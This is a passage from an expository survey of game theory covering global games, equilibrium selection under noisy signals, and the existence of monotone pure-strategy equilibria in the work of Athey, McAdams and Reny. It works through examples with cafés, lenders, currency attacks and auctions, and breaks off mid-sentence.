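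For example, two partners each choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and their output is the lower of the two efforts. Each unit of output is worth $\theta$ to each partner, and the first unit of effort costs 1 and the second costs 2. If both partners know that $\theta = 3$, any matching pair of efforts is an equilibrium, since neither gains by working more or less than the other. With noisy signals, a partner at the cutoff between 0 and 1 thinks the other will work with probability 1/2, so the first unit of effort is worthwhile if $\theta/2$ is above 1. By the same reasoning, the second unit is worthwhile if $\theta/2$ is above 2. The partners therefore choose 0 when $\theta$ is below 2, 1 when it is between 2 and 4, and 2 when it is above 4.

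With $n$ partners, extra effort is worthwhile only if all the others make it too, and a partner whose signal is at the common cutoff has the lowest signal with probability $1/n$. With five partners, the cutoffs are 5 and 10. Basteck and colleagues show that if the partners differ, a step up is worthwhile when the partners' cost-benefit ratios for that step sum to less than 1.

Adding a third action can also change the choice between the first two. In another of their examples, three lenders decide whether to refinance a firm. A lender who refuses keeps 1. An unsecured loan pays 0 if nobody else lends, 2/3 if the firm gets only part of the money, and 2 if both other lenders make large enough commitments. With only these two actions, a lender at the cutoff thinks it equally likely that none, one or both of the others will lend. The loan is then worth $(0 + 2/3 + 2)/3 = 8/9$ on average, which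 is less than 1, so nobody lends.

Now let the firm also offer a secured loan, with these payoffs:

| | Nobody else lends | Partial refinancing | Full refinancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Secured loan | 2/3 | 4/3 | 3/2 |
| Unsecured loan | 0 | 2/3 | 2 |

Refinancing counts as partial if only one of the other two lends, or if both make secured loans. In the step from refusing to a secured loan, the loan is worth $(2/3 + 4/3 + 4/3)/3 = 10/9$, so lenders make it. In the step from secured to unsecured loans, the unsecured loan is worth $(2/3 + 2 + 2)/3 = 14/9$ and the secured one $(4/3 + 3/2 + 3/2)/3 = 13/9$. Everybody therefore ends up making unsecured loans, but the availability of the secured loan, which nobody chooses, makes unsecured lending safer.

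### When the distribution of the errors decides

In the lending game, the solution does not depend on the shape of the errors, because each step is a two-action game among identical players. In general, the solution can depend on that shape. Morris and Shin describe a version of the currency attack, developed with Corsetti and Dasgupta, in which one trader is large. Suppose the large trader controls 40% of the money, many small traders control the rest, and attacking costs 0.5.

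If the large trader's signal is much more precise than the others', the large trader attacks whenever doing so would make the attack succeed. A small trader at the cutoff treats the share $s$ of small traders who attack as uniform between 0 and 1. The attack succeeds if $0.4 + 0.6s \ge \theta$, which has probability 0.5 at the critical state $\theta = 0.7$.

If the large trader's signal is much less precise, then near the critical state the large trader attacks about half the time, whatever the small traders have seen. At $\theta = 0.5$, the small traders succeed alone with probability 1/6, and with probability 4/6 they succeed only if the large trader joins in. Their total probability of success is $1/6 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4/6 = 0.5$, so the critical state is now 0.5. In states between 0.5 and 0.7, the currency falls if the large trader is better informed than the small traders and survives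 if the large trader is worse informed, with the same payoffs in both cases.

With two identical players, whether the distribution of errors affects which equilibrium they reach depends on the number of actions. With three actions there are two cutoffs. If both players' errors have the same distribution, a player at either cutoff thinks the other is equally likely to be above or below it. The only other belief that matters is the probability, for a player at the upper cutoff, that the other is above the lower one. Under any distribution of errors, this probability can take any value between 1/2 and 1, depending on the distance between the cutoffs. The distribution therefore does not affect which equilibrium the players reach, as Basteck and Daniëls (2011) prove in *Every symmetric 3×3 global game of strategic complementarities has noise-independent selection*.

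With four actions, there are three cutoffs and two distances between them, but three probabilities to match. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner gave an example of a symmetric game with two players and four actions in which the errors decide the outcome. The following game has the same property. The entries are the row player's payoffs, and the other player's are symmetric:

| | Other plays 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
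|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Play 1 | −6 | −6 | −6 | 94 |
| Play 2 | −86 | 14 | 14 | 114 |
| Play 3 | −166 | −66 | 34 | 134 |

If both players know the payoffs, there are two pure equilibria, one in which both play 0 and one in which both play 3. For a player to move from 0 to 3 through a series of cutoffs, three conditions must hold. Moving from 0 to 1 is worthwhile if the other player plays 3 with probability at least 6%, from 1 to 2 if the other plays 1 or higher with probability at least 80%, and from 2 to 3 if the other plays 2 or higher with probability at least 80%.

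The 80% conditions force the cutoffs apart. A player at the second cutoff must be 80% sure that the other's signal is above the first, and a player at the third must be 80% sure that it is above the second. If the errors are normal, a player at the first cutoff then thinks that the other is above the third with a probability of at most 4.6%. This is below 6%, so the climb fails and both players choose 0. If the errors have an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail, the probability can be as high as 8%, and both players choose 3. (Cutting the tail off far out, to keep the errors bounded, would not change this.)

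Basteck and colleagues list which games with complements are safe from this problem. The table shows whether the errors can decide the outcome:

| | Two actions each | Three each | Four each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, symmetric payoffs | No | No | Yes |
| Three or more players, symmetric payoffs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two players, unequal payoffs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three or more players, unequal payoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

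They also prove that in a two-player game where one player has only two actions, the distribution of the errors never affects which equilibrium is selected, however many actions the other player has. The player with two actions has a single cutoff, so there is exactly one distance between cutoffs for each probability that has to match.

A stricter test is whether an equilibrium survives every small departure from common knowledge of the payoffs, not only those in which errors are independent of the state. *On the relationship between robustness to incomplete information and noise-independent selection* (Oyama and Takahashi, 2011) shows that some symmetric games with two players and three actions have no equilibrium that passes this test, even though all global games select the same equilibrium.

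Frankel, Morris and Pauzner's result also assumes that the payoffs vary with a single number. Van Damme and Carlsson's theorem for two players and two actions is more general because it lets players see each entry of the payoff table with its own error. Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, finds that with such errors and more than two actions, several equilibria may remain as the errors vanish. If the errors are symmetric, a two-player game with complements has a unique limit exactly when its payoffs satisfy a generalised version of the potential condition in Beggs's work on learning. Veiel gives an example that easily violates this condition.

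## Ordered actions and the single crossing condition, 1994 to 2001

The results on global games relied on complements, and those on private costs relied on independent types. In 2001 Susan Athey proved an existence theorem that needs neither. It requires only that players with higher types prefer higher actions when the other players' actions also rise with their types. Her proof starts from a 1994 result about a single decision maker's choices.

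### When higher types choose higher actions

Two competing cafés each charge 4, 5 or 6 for lunch. Café 1 sells $11 - 2a_1 + a_2$ lunches, where $a_1$ is its own price and $a_2$ is its rival's. Café 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. A café's type $t$ is its cost of making one lunch. The two costs are independent and uniform between 0 and 4, and each café knows only its own.

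Suppose café 2 charges 5 on average. Café 1 then expects to sell $16 - 2a_1$ lunches, so its expected profit is $8(4-t)$ at a price of 4, $6(5-t)$ at a price of 5 and $4(6-t)$ at a price of 6. Raising the price from 4 to 5 changes profit by $2t-2$, raising it from 5 to 6 changes it by $2t-6$, and raising it from 4 to 6 changes it by $4t-8$. Each difference crosses zero once, from negative to positive, at costs of 1, 3 and 2 respectively. Café 1 should therefore charge 4 if its cost is below 1, 5 if its cost is between 1 and 3, and 6 if its cost is above 3. The crossing at 2 does not affect the choice, because at that cost a price of 4 or 6 earns 16 and a price of 5 earns 18.

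Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, found a necessary and sufficient condition for the best choices to rise in this way. For actions that are single numbers, let $h(a,t)$ be the payoff of type $t$ from action $a$. The function has the single crossing property if, for every pair of actions $a_H > a_L$ and every pair of types $t_H > t_L$,

$$h(a_H,t_L) - h(a_L,t_L) \ge 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad h(a_H,t_H) - h(a_L,t_H) \ge 0,$$

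and the same holds with both inequalities strict. With two actions, this is the single crossing of the payoff difference. With more actions, it applies to every pair and not only to neighbouring ones.

A type may have several best actions, so stating the theorem requires a way to compare sets. Let $A$ be the set of best actions for a low type and $B$ the set for a higher type. The set $B$ is higher than $A$ in the "strong set order" if, whenever an action in $A$ is above an action in $B$, both actions belong to both sets. For example, the set of prices {5, 6} is higher than {4, 5}. The set {5} is not higher than {4, 6}, because 6 is above 5 and 5 is not in {4, 6}.

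Quah and Strulovici (2010), in *Aggregating the single crossing property*, state the theorem for this case: the set of best actions rises with the type for every menu of actions if and only if the payoff has the single crossing property. The property is necessary because, if some pair of actions violates it, the best choice for a player offered only those two will fall somewhere as the type rises.

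The single crossing condition concerns only the signs of payoff differences, so multiplying all of a type's payoffs by a positive number doesn't affect it, whereas increasing differences may fail after such a change. When an action consists of several numbers, such as a price and an opening time, Shannon and Milgrom also require the numbers to reinforce one another. *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) relaxes this requirement for comparisons between two given situations, but its condition is the same as single crossing when actions are single numbers.

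### Athey's condition

Athey's single crossing condition for games is the weaker of the two versions in the first section. It requires each player's expected payoff to have the single crossing property only when the other players use monotone strategies. Athey proves that a game with finitely many actions has a pure equilibrium in monotone strategies if it satisfies this condition and the types have a bounded joint density.

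The condition allows substitutes, as in the lamp game. Xavier Vives's earlier theorem, from 1990, instead requires that when one player's strategy rises at every type, the others' best replies rise too. It does not require any player's strategy to be monotone in the type.

### A strategy as a list of jump points

Suppose a player has $M+1$ actions in a fixed order, $A_0 < A_1 < \dots < A_M$. A monotone strategy is then a step function of the player's type, described completely by the $M$ types at which it steps up, $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_M$. In the café game, these jump points are $(1, 3)$. If two jump points are equal, the strategy skips an action. For example, $(2, 2)$ means that a café charges 4 when its cost is below 2 and 6 when its cost is above 2.

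Athey looks for an equilibrium among these lists. The possible lists for one café form a triangle, the set of points with $0 \le x_1 \le x_2 \le 4$. In general, the possible lists form a closed, bounded and convex set, where convex means that the average of any two lists is also a possible list.

For any lists that the other players use, the single crossing condition and Milgrom and Shannon's theorem imply that a player's set of best actions rises with the player's type. The player can therefore choose a best action for each type so that higher types never take lower actions, and the jump points of this strategy form a list that is a best response to the other players' lists.

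There may be several best lists, because a player may be indifferent over a range of types. The proof needs the set of best lists to be convex. Suppose one best list for a café is $(1, 1)$, which goes straight from 4 to 6 at a cost of 1, and another is $(2, 3)$. Under their average, $(1.5, 2)$, a café with a cost of 1.7 charges 5, which it does under neither original list. But 6 is a best price at a cost of 1.7 by the first list, and 5 is a best price at a cost of 2.5 by the second. So 5 must also be a best price at 1.7, because the best prices rise in the strong set order. Athey proves that the same reasoning covers every average of two best lists.

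Without single crossing, the set of best cutoffs can fail to be convex. Suppose types are uniform between 0 and 1, and acting gives 1 to types below 1/2 and −1 to types above. A player who can only use rules of the form "act above $x$" does best with $x = 0$ or $x = 1$, which both give 0 on average, while $x = 1/2$ gives −1/2. A small change in the opponent's behaviour could then move the best cutoff from one end of the range to the other, and there might be no pair of cutoffs that are best replies to each other.

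Finally, the argument requires continuity. If a player's type distribution is atomless, a small shift in that player's jump points changes the action of only a small share of types, so the others' expected payoffs change only slightly. A limit of best lists is therefore a best list against the limit of the others' lists. Continuity would fail if one tenth of cafés had a cost of exactly 1, because moving the jump from just above 1 to just below it would abruptly raise the average price by 0.1.

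Kakutani's fixed point theorem now applies. If a rule assigns to each point of a closed, bounded convex set a nonempty convex subset of that set, and the rule is continuous in the sense just described, then some point belongs to the subset assigned to it. Here a point is a collection of lists, one for each player, and its subset contains the best replies to them. A collection that belongs to its own subset is therefore an equilibrium. As with a single cutoff, the actions of types exactly at the jump points do not matter.

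With two actions, $M$ is 1, so the list is a single cutoff and the strategy is a threshold strategy. In a two-player game, the pair of cutoffs is a point in a rectangle, and by the theorem, the cutoffs in at least one such pair are best replies to each other.

The theorem does not provide a method for finding the jump points. For the cafés, they can be found by repeatedly taking the best reply. If the rival always charges 4, the best list is $(1.5, 3.5)$. The best reply to that is $(1.125, 3.125)$, the next is about $(1.03, 3.03)$, and the lists converge to $(1, 3)$. A café using that list charges 4 with probability 1/4, 5 with probability 1/2 and 6 with probability 1/4, so its average price is 5, as the calculation above assumed. Athey reports that simple repetition did not seem to converge in her numerical trials. She computed several examples by moving only part of the way towards the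 best reply at each step, or with standard methods for solving systems of equations.

### From a few prices to any price

A café can in fact charge any price. If prices between 4 and 6 go up in steps of 0.1, the equilibrium strategy has twenty jump points, at costs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 3.9. If any price in the range is allowed, a café with cost $t$ charges $4 + t/2$ in equilibrium. With steps of 0.1, the equilibrium price is never more than 0.05 from this.

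Athey proves that a monotone equilibrium exists with a continuum of actions by using finer and finer grids of actions. Each grid gives a game with finitely many actions, which has a monotone equilibrium. The equilibrium strategies are monotone and stay within fixed bounds, so by Helly's selection theorem a subsequence of them converges to monotone strategies. If payoffs are continuous in the actions, the limit is an equilibrium, because almost every type on each grid does at least as well with its own action as with any other available action, and this inequality carries over to the limit.

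Monotonicity is essential here. The approximate solutions to matching pennies, which alternated between heads and tails over ever narrower strips, do not converge to any pure strategy. Athey notes that her condition fails in Khan and Sun's earlier examples of games with a continuum of actions and no pure equilibrium.

Auctions need an extra argument because their payoffs are not continuous. In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A bidder who goes from just below a rival's bid to just above it suddenly wins the prize. This jump would be a problem if, in the limit, two bidders both made the same bid for a range of types. Athey rules this out by showing that, on a fine enough grid, both ranges of types would bid very close to that amount, so most types of one bidder could gain by bidding slightly more and beating every type in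 the other's range. This step requires assumptions on the bidders' values, for instance that a bidder with a higher type gains more from winning.

### Payoffs and beliefs that give single crossing

Applying the theorem requires checking the single crossing condition. Athey gives two sets of assumptions that guarantee it, both about payoffs before they are averaged over the other players' types.

A function of several variables is supermodular if raising one variable never lowers the gain from raising another. For smooth functions this means that

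$$\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } i \ne j.$$

In the café game, raising the price from 4 to 5 changes café 1's profit by $a_2 + 2t_1 - 7$. This change increases with the rival's price and café 1's own cost, and it does not depend on the rival's cost. Raising the price from 5 to 6 changes the profit by $a_2 + 2t_1 - 11$, which depends on these variables in the same way.

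Types are affiliated if their joint density $f$ is large where types are high together or low together. For two players, it must satisfy

$$f(t_H, s_H)\,f(t_L, s_L) \;\ge\; f(t_H, s_L)\,f(t_L, s_H)$$

for all $t_H > t_L$ and $s_H > s_L$. Independent types satisfy this with equality, and normally distributed types with a positive correlation satisfy it too. An equivalent statement is that, as a player's own type rises, any higher type of the other player becomes more likely relative to any lower one.

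In Athey's first set of assumptions, types are affiliated, and each player's payoff is supermodular in all the actions and also in the player's own action and each player's type. Suppose a player compares two actions while the others use monotone strategies. The gain from the higher action never falls as the others' types rise, because neither the rise in their types nor the resulting change in their actions can reduce it. When the player's own type rises, the gain never falls for given types of the others, and affiliation leads the player to expect those types to be higher. The expected gain therefore never falls as the player's own type rises.

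If high costs for one café go with low costs for the other, the effects oppose each other. In the extreme case, café 2's cost is always 4 minus café 1's. If café 2 follows the monotone strategy of charging 4 at costs below 2 and 6 at costs above 2, café 1 faces a price of 6 when its own cost $t$ is below 2 and a price of 4 when $t$ is above 2. Café 1's gain from charging 6 instead of 4 is $4t - 6$ in the first range and $4t - 10$ in the second. The gain turns positive at 1.5, negative at 2 and positive again at 2.5, so the single crossing condition fails.

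If the cafés could charge only 4 or 6, café 1's best reply would be to charge 6 at costs between 1.5 and 2 and at costs above 2.5. If they can also charge 5, the best reply happens to rise with cost, with jumps at 0.5 and 3.5. Milgrom and Shannon's theorem is stated for every menu because the best choice from one menu can rise with the type even when the single crossing property fails.

Positively correlated signals need not be affiliated. In the bank run example of the previous section, the signals were positively correlated, but a depositor with a middle signal assigned probability 0.43 to the other having a high signal, while a depositor with a high signal assigned only 0.33. Athey's first result, for supermodular payoffs, needs less than affiliation. It is enough that when one player's type rises, the others' types are at least as likely to lie in any set that includes every combination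 of types higher than one already in it.

### Averages, ratios and the pricing game

Single crossing in every possible situation, together with affiliated types, does not guarantee single crossing of a player's expected gain from a higher action. The player averages over situations, and the average of two functions that each cross zero at most once, from below, may cross it from above. Suppose the gain from a higher action is −1 for a low type and −2 for a high type in one situation, and 2 and 1 in another. Neither gain changes sign as the type rises, but if the two situations are equally likely, the average gain falls from 1/2 to −1/2. Quah and Strulovici give a condition under which this cannot happen.

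Single crossing fails here because the ratio of the loss to the gain rises from 1/2 for the low type to 2 for the high type. Quah and Strulovici prove that, for two single crossing functions, every weighted sum with positive weights is single crossing if and only if this ratio never rises with the type wherever the functions have opposite signs. The condition holds when both functions are increasing, as they are with supermodular payoffs, because losses then shrink and gains grow as the type rises.

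Athey's second set of assumptions covers some payoffs that are not supermodular. A positive function is log-supermodular if its logarithm is supermodular, meaning that raising one variable never lowers the proportional gain from raising another. If payoffs are nonnegative and log-supermodular in all actions and types, and types are affiliated, the single crossing condition holds.

Profit in a pricing game can be log-supermodular without being supermodular. Suppose that demand at café 1 is instead $8a_2/a_1^2$, where $a_1$ is its own price and $a_2$ is its rival's, and that its cost per unit is 1. When the rival charges 2, café 1 earns 4 at a price of 2 and 3 at a price of 4. When the rival charges 4, it earns 8 and 6 at those prices. Raising its price from 2 to 4 lowers café 1's profit by 1 in the first case and by 2 in the second, so the profit is not supermodular. It is log-supermodular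 because the ratio of profit at the higher price to profit at the lower price is 3/4 in both cases.

For private costs that are independent, the argument takes one line and needs no assumption about how customers respond to prices, as long as expected sales are positive. Let $Q(a)$ be the sales that a café expects at price $a$, given whatever its rival does. Its expected profit is $(a - t)\,Q(a)$, and the ratio of the profits at a high and a low price is

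$$\frac{a_H - t}{a_L - t}\cdot\frac{Q(a_H)}{Q(a_L)}.$$

When the cost is below both prices, the first factor rises with $t$ and the second does not depend on it. The ratio therefore crosses 1 at most once, from below, and the higher price is better exactly when the ratio is above 1. If the cost lies between the two prices, only the higher price can make a profit. Single crossing therefore holds against every strategy of the rival, so every equilibrium is monotone, as with the private costs of earlier sections. Athey makes the same point about first-price auctions in which bidders know their own values, the values are independent, and bidders are not too fond of risk.

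If costs are affiliated, café 1's expected sales also depend on its own cost, because a high cost suggests that the rival's cost and price are high. In that case, the second factor must not fall as $t$ rises. Log-supermodular demand ensures this, because it means that customers are less sensitive to a café's price when its rival charges more. Athey lists several standard demand functions with this property. The theorem then gives an equilibrium in which cafés with higher costs charge higher prices, but it no longer rules out other equilibria.

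In auctions where each bidder's value may depend on the others' signals, affiliated signals may not be enough to guarantee the single crossing condition. Reny and Zamir's *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions* (2004) gives an example with three bidders. Bidders 2 and 3 bid more when their signals are higher, with bids below 5 for signals in the lower half of the range and between 5 and 6 for signals in the upper half. Bidder 1 compares a bid of 6, which always wins, with a bid of 5, which wins only if both of the others have low signals. Bidder 2's signal is independent of the other two signals, but if bidder 1's signal is high, bidder 3's signal is twice as likely to be high as low.

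| Signals of bidders 2 and 3 | Value of the prize to bidder 1 | Gain from bidding 6 instead of 5 | Probability if bidder 1's signal is low | Probability if it is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 1 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Only bidder 3's is high | 2 | −4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Only bidder 2's is high | 8 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Both high | 9 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Bidder 1 is indifferent between the two bids with a low signal, but is better off by 1/6 with the lower bid when the signal is high. Although the signals are affiliated, a high signal for bidder 1 shifts probability from a loss of 1 to a loss of 4, which outweighs the shift from a gain of 2 to a gain of 3.

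Both bids lose money on average in this example, so bidder 1 would rather stay out. Reny and Zamir show that, in a broad class of first-price auctions with affiliated signals, single crossing fails only when both bids being compared lose money or when a bid ties for the win with positive probability. They use this to prove that a monotone equilibrium exists.

### Turning substitutes into complements

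The assumption of supermodular payoffs excludes substitutes, but in a two-player game, reversing the order of one player's actions can turn substitutes into complements. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, describe this for two firms choosing how much to produce, where each wants to produce less if the other produces more. If firm 2's action is measured by how little it produces, firm 2 wants to raise its action when firm 1 produces more, and firm 1 wants to produce more when firm 2 raises its action. The relabelling makes the actions complements without changing the game.

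The relabelling also affects types. If neighbour 1's actions in the lamp game are ordered "wait, pay" and neighbour 2's are ordered "pay, wait", then neighbour 1's type must be the negative of the cost, as before, but neighbour 2's type must be the cost itself, so that higher types want the higher action. For these types to be affiliated, the two costs must be independent or tend to move in opposite directions. When both neighbours call the same electrician, their costs move together and Athey's assumptions fail, which fits the earlier finding that the best reply to a threshold strategy was not a threshold strategy.

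Threshold strategies work well when the neighbours' costs move in opposite directions. Suppose that neighbour 2's cost is always 2 minus neighbour 1's, and that each neighbour pays to mend the lamp if their own cost is below 1. A neighbour with a cost below 1 knows that the other will not pay, and so gains by paying. A neighbour with a cost above 1 knows that the other will pay, and so has no reason to. The rule is therefore an equilibrium, and the neighbour with the lower cost always mends the lamp.

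Relabelling does not work when three players' actions are all substitutes for one another. Each player's actions can be ordered in only two directions, so at least two of the three players must have the same direction, and their actions remain substitutes.

### Other equilibria, other orders and other shapes

Athey's theorem guarantees at least one monotone equilibrium. The lamp game with costs between 0 and 1/2 has three, and games that satisfy the single crossing condition can also have equilibria that are not monotone. For example, suppose two friends each decide whether to go to the beach. The payoff from going is 1 if the other goes and −1 if not, plus $t/100$, where $t$ is the temperature on the friend's own thermometer. The payoff from staying at home is 0. The two readings always lie in the same band, which is equally likely to be 0 to 10, 10 to 20 or 20 to 30 degrees. Within the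 band, the readings are independent and uniform.

These readings are affiliated and the payoffs are supermodular, so the single crossing condition holds. Within each band, it is an equilibrium for both friends to go or for both to stay at home. Any combination of these choices across the three bands is also an equilibrium, so there are eight, of which four are monotone. In one of the others, the friends go when it is cold or hot and stay at home in between.

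The theorem also needs one order on the actions that gives single crossing for every pair of actions and every type. Ignoring reversals, two actions have only one order, but three actions have three, and none of them may give single crossing when the choice is among three candidates or three routes to work. Vives and Vravosinos point out that the modeller chooses the order, and that someone who already knew the equilibria could usually find an order that makes the actions complements, though they add that this is of little practical use. Reny's *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games* later extended Athey's theorem to actions and types that are only partially ordered.

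Athey also considered strategies that are not monotone but change direction a limited number of times. Suppose that each player has a bound on the number of changes, and that a player's best reply stays within the bound whenever the other players stay within theirs. An equilibrium within the bounds then exists if the sets of best replies are convex. Matching pennies on the triangle fails this condition as well as the original one, because one player wants to copy the opponent's strategy, while the opponent wants to reverse that player's.

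Von Neumann's poker has such bounds on how often a strategy changes direction. Player 2's best reply to any way of betting is to call above some cutoff, because a better hand beats more of the bets. Player 1 replies best to a cutoff either by betting with the worst and best hands, which involves one change of direction, or by using a strategy with none. But single crossing no longer guarantees that the set of best replies is convex, so Athey assumed that almost every type has only one best action. The poker equilibrium violates this assumption because player 2 is indifferent over a wide range of hands.

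## Several dimensions and weaker conditions, 2003 to 2012

Athey's theorem describes each player's type and action by a single number each. In practice a type is often a list, such as a cost and a value, and an action can be a list too, such as a bid for each of several items. Lists are harder to handle because, unlike single numbers, two of them may have no natural ranking.

### A boundary in place of a cutoff

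Return to the two neighbours, and suppose that each has a private value $v$ for a working lamp as well as a private cost $c$ of mending it. All four numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the other neighbour pays with probability $p$, paying brings $v - c$ and waiting brings $pv$, so the payoff difference is

$$D(v,c) = (1-p)\,v - c.$$

A neighbour pays when $c$ is below $(1-p)v$, which happens with probability $(1-p)/2$. In equilibrium $p = (1-p)/2$, so $p = 1/3$, and each neighbour pays when the cost is below two thirds of the value.

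A neighbour with a value of 0.9 and a cost of 0.5 has more reason to pay than one with a value of 0.6 and a cost of 0.6, so it makes sense to call the first type higher. But a neighbour with a value of 0.9 and a cost of 0.7 has both a stronger reason to pay and a stronger reason not to than one with a value of 0.3 and a cost of 0.1. The usual order on lists ranks one type above another only if it is at least as high in every entry, counting a lower cost as higher, so it leaves this pair unranked. Monotonicity restricts a strategy only on pairs that the order ranks, so a strategy can be monotone even if the second neighbour pays and the first does not.

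With two actions and a two-number type, a monotone strategy divides the plane into a region where the player acts and one where the player does not. A higher value or a lower cost never moves a player out of the acting region. The boundary between the regions replaces the cutoff, but it can be any curve that satisfies this condition, so a single number no longer describes it. In this example the boundary is a straight line because the payoff is linear in the two private numbers. Later work has studied this linear case separately.

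### Actions with several parts

McAdams (2003), in *Isotone Equilibrium in Games of Incomplete Information*, extended Athey's theorem to games in which actions and types are lists of numbers. Each player has finitely many actions, and types have an atomless distribution. If two actions are available, so are the lists formed by taking the larger and the smaller of their entries, entry by entry. A monotone ("isotone") pure equilibrium exists if, whenever the other players use monotone strategies, each player's expected payoff is quasi-supermodular in the player's own action and satisfies single crossing in the player's own action and type, for actions and types that the order ranks.

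Quasi-supermodularity requires that if raising one part of an action is worthwhile when the other parts are low, it is still worthwhile when they are high.

The theorem can fail without quasi-supermodularity, as in the case of a shop whose type $t$ lies between 0 and 1. The shop's payoff is 0 if it neither advertises nor stays open late, $1+t$ if it only advertises, $3t$ if it only stays open late, and $4t - 9$ if it does both, which overstretches the staff. Each step up, from neither to one or from one to both, gains more when $t$ is higher, so single crossing holds for every ranked pair of actions. But the best choice is advertising alone when $t$ is below 1/2 and staying open late alone when $t$ is above 1/2, so the shop stops advertising as its type rises. Single crossing does not rule this out because these two choices are unranked. Quasi-supermodularity fails because advertising raises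 the payoff if the shop closes early but lowers it if the shop stays open late.

McAdams shows that the two conditions hold in games with affiliated types and payoffs that are supermodular or log-supermodular, as in Athey's one-number case.

### Shrinking the set of best replies

Athey and McAdams both had to prove that each player's set of monotone best replies is convex to apply a standard fixed point theorem. In 2011 Reny found that convexity was unnecessary. He used Eilenberg and Montgomery's 1946 fixed point theorem, which requires only that the set of best replies be contractible. A set is contractible if one can shrink it continuously to a point without leaving it. Every convex set is contractible, but some contractible sets, such as a plus sign, are not convex.

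The proof of contractibility is short. A strategy is a best reply if and only if it gives almost every type a best action, so a strategy that copies one best reply for some types and another for the rest is also a best reply.

Suppose the café from the previous section has $(2, 3)$ as a best list, so it charges 4 at costs below 2, 5 at costs between 2 and 3, and 6 above 3. Suppose also that its highest monotone best reply is $(1, 1)$, which jumps from 4 to 6 at a cost of 1. We can combine the two lists by drawing a line at some cost and using the first list below the line and the second above it. As the line moves down from 4 to 0, the combined list changes from $(2, 3)$ to $(1, 1)$. With the line at 2.5 it is $(2, 2.5)$, at 1.5 it is $(1.5, 1.5)$, and from 1 downwards it is $(1, 1)$. Every combined list is a monotone best reply, and the change is continuous because types are atomless. The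 same procedure takes every monotone best reply to $(1, 1)$, so the set of monotone best replies is contractible.

Single crossing is needed only before this argument, to guarantee that a monotone best reply exists. Reny's theorem therefore assumes that, whenever the others use monotone strategies, each player has a monotone best reply. It also assumes that combining two such replies, by giving each type the lowest action that is at least as high as both, produces another best reply. When actions are single numbers, the second assumption holds automatically, because the higher of two best actions is itself a best action. The theorem covers some first-price auctions of the kind that Reny and Zamir studied, where single crossing can fail although monotone best replies exist.

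The method also works when the set of monotone strategies cannot be made convex. Suppose a council can repave the north road, the south road, half of each, or both in full. The order ranks the full job above the other three plans but does not rank those three against each other. With a one-number type, a monotone strategy must therefore choose one of the three plans below some cutoff and the full job above it. The set of such strategies looks like three line segments that meet at one point, the strategy of always doing the full job. No relabelling makes this set convex, but it can be shrunk continuously to the meeting point.

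Reny's theorem also allows infinite-dimensional types and actions. In a share auction, for example, a bidder's type can be a marginal value curve and the action can be a demand schedule. When individual types have positive probability, Reny obtains equilibria in monotone mixed strategies, in which no action that a higher type might take lies below one that a lower type might take.

The modeller may also choose the order on types, within limits. If all the types lay on a falling diagonal, so that a higher first number always went with a lower second one, the usual order would rank no two of them. Every strategy would then count as monotone, so the proof could not rely on monotonicity to restrict the strategies. Reny's conditions rule this out by requiring that any atomless set of types with positive probability contains some ranked pairs.

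### Higher values, lower bids

This freedom to choose the order matters in auctions of several identical items. In a uniform-price auction of two items, each bidder submits one bid for a first item and one for a second. The two highest bids win, and the winners pay the third-highest bid for each item. A bidder's type is a pair of values, $t_1$ for the first item and $t_2$ for the second, with $t_1 \ge t_2$. One would expect a bidder with higher values for both items to bid at least as much for each.

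Risk aversion can reverse this. Suppose the rivals' highest bid is 4 for certain, and their second-highest is 4 or 0 with equal probability. A bidder who bids high for both items wins both and pays 4 for each. A bidder who bids high for one item and 0 for the other wins one item and pays the rivals' second-highest bid, which is 4 or 0. Let the bidder's utility be the logarithm of the surplus. An even chance of a surplus of $x$ or $y$ is then as good as a sure surplus of $\sqrt{xy}$.

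| Values $(t_1, t_2)$ | Surplus from two items | Surplus from one item | Sure amount equally good | Best bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 5.5) | 3.5 | 2 or 6 | 3.46 | For both |
| (12, 5.7) | 9.7 | 8 or 12 | 9.80 | For one only |

The second bidder values both items more than the first does, but bids less for the second item. Bidding for a single item is a gamble on the price, and a bidder who gains a lot from the first item can take that risk.

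This example concerns a best reply to given rivals, but McAdams (2007), in *On the failure of monotonicity in uniform-price auctions*, showed that monotonicity can also fail in equilibrium. Bidders with strictly higher values for every unit may bid strictly less on some units, even though nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. McAdams notes that this does not happen when bidders want only one unit, or when they are risk-neutral and have independent private values. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (He, Sun and Xu, 2026) describes two of McAdams's auctions in which every equilibrium in weakly undominated strategies is non-monotone, and notes that both lie outside the conditions of Athey, McAdams and Reny.

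The qualification about dominated strategies is needed because a uniform-price auction always has trivial equilibria, in which one bidder bids very high for every unit, the others bid zero, and nobody gains by changing. These equilibria are monotone, but they are of little use for predicting how people bid.

McAdams, in *Bidding Lower with Higher Values in Multi-Object Auction*, finds that bids can fall as values rise not only under risk aversion but also when bidders have one-dimensional, affiliated types. McAdams (2006), in *Monotone Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions*, proves that with risk-neutral bidders and independent types, there is a monotone equilibrium, in which bids do not fall as values rise. This holds under a variety of payment rules, even if a bidder's values depend on the others' information. Every other equilibrium, including mixed ones, leads to the same allocation and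 expected payments as a monotone one.

### An order built for the auction

Reny handled risk-averse bidders by changing the order on types. A bidder should bid more for the second item when winning it adds more utility, and with risk aversion a higher $t_1$ reduces that added utility. So he ranks one type above another only if its $t_2$ is higher by enough to offset its higher $t_1$.

With two items and values between 0 and 1, the surplus always lies between −2 and 2. Let $u$ be the utility function and set

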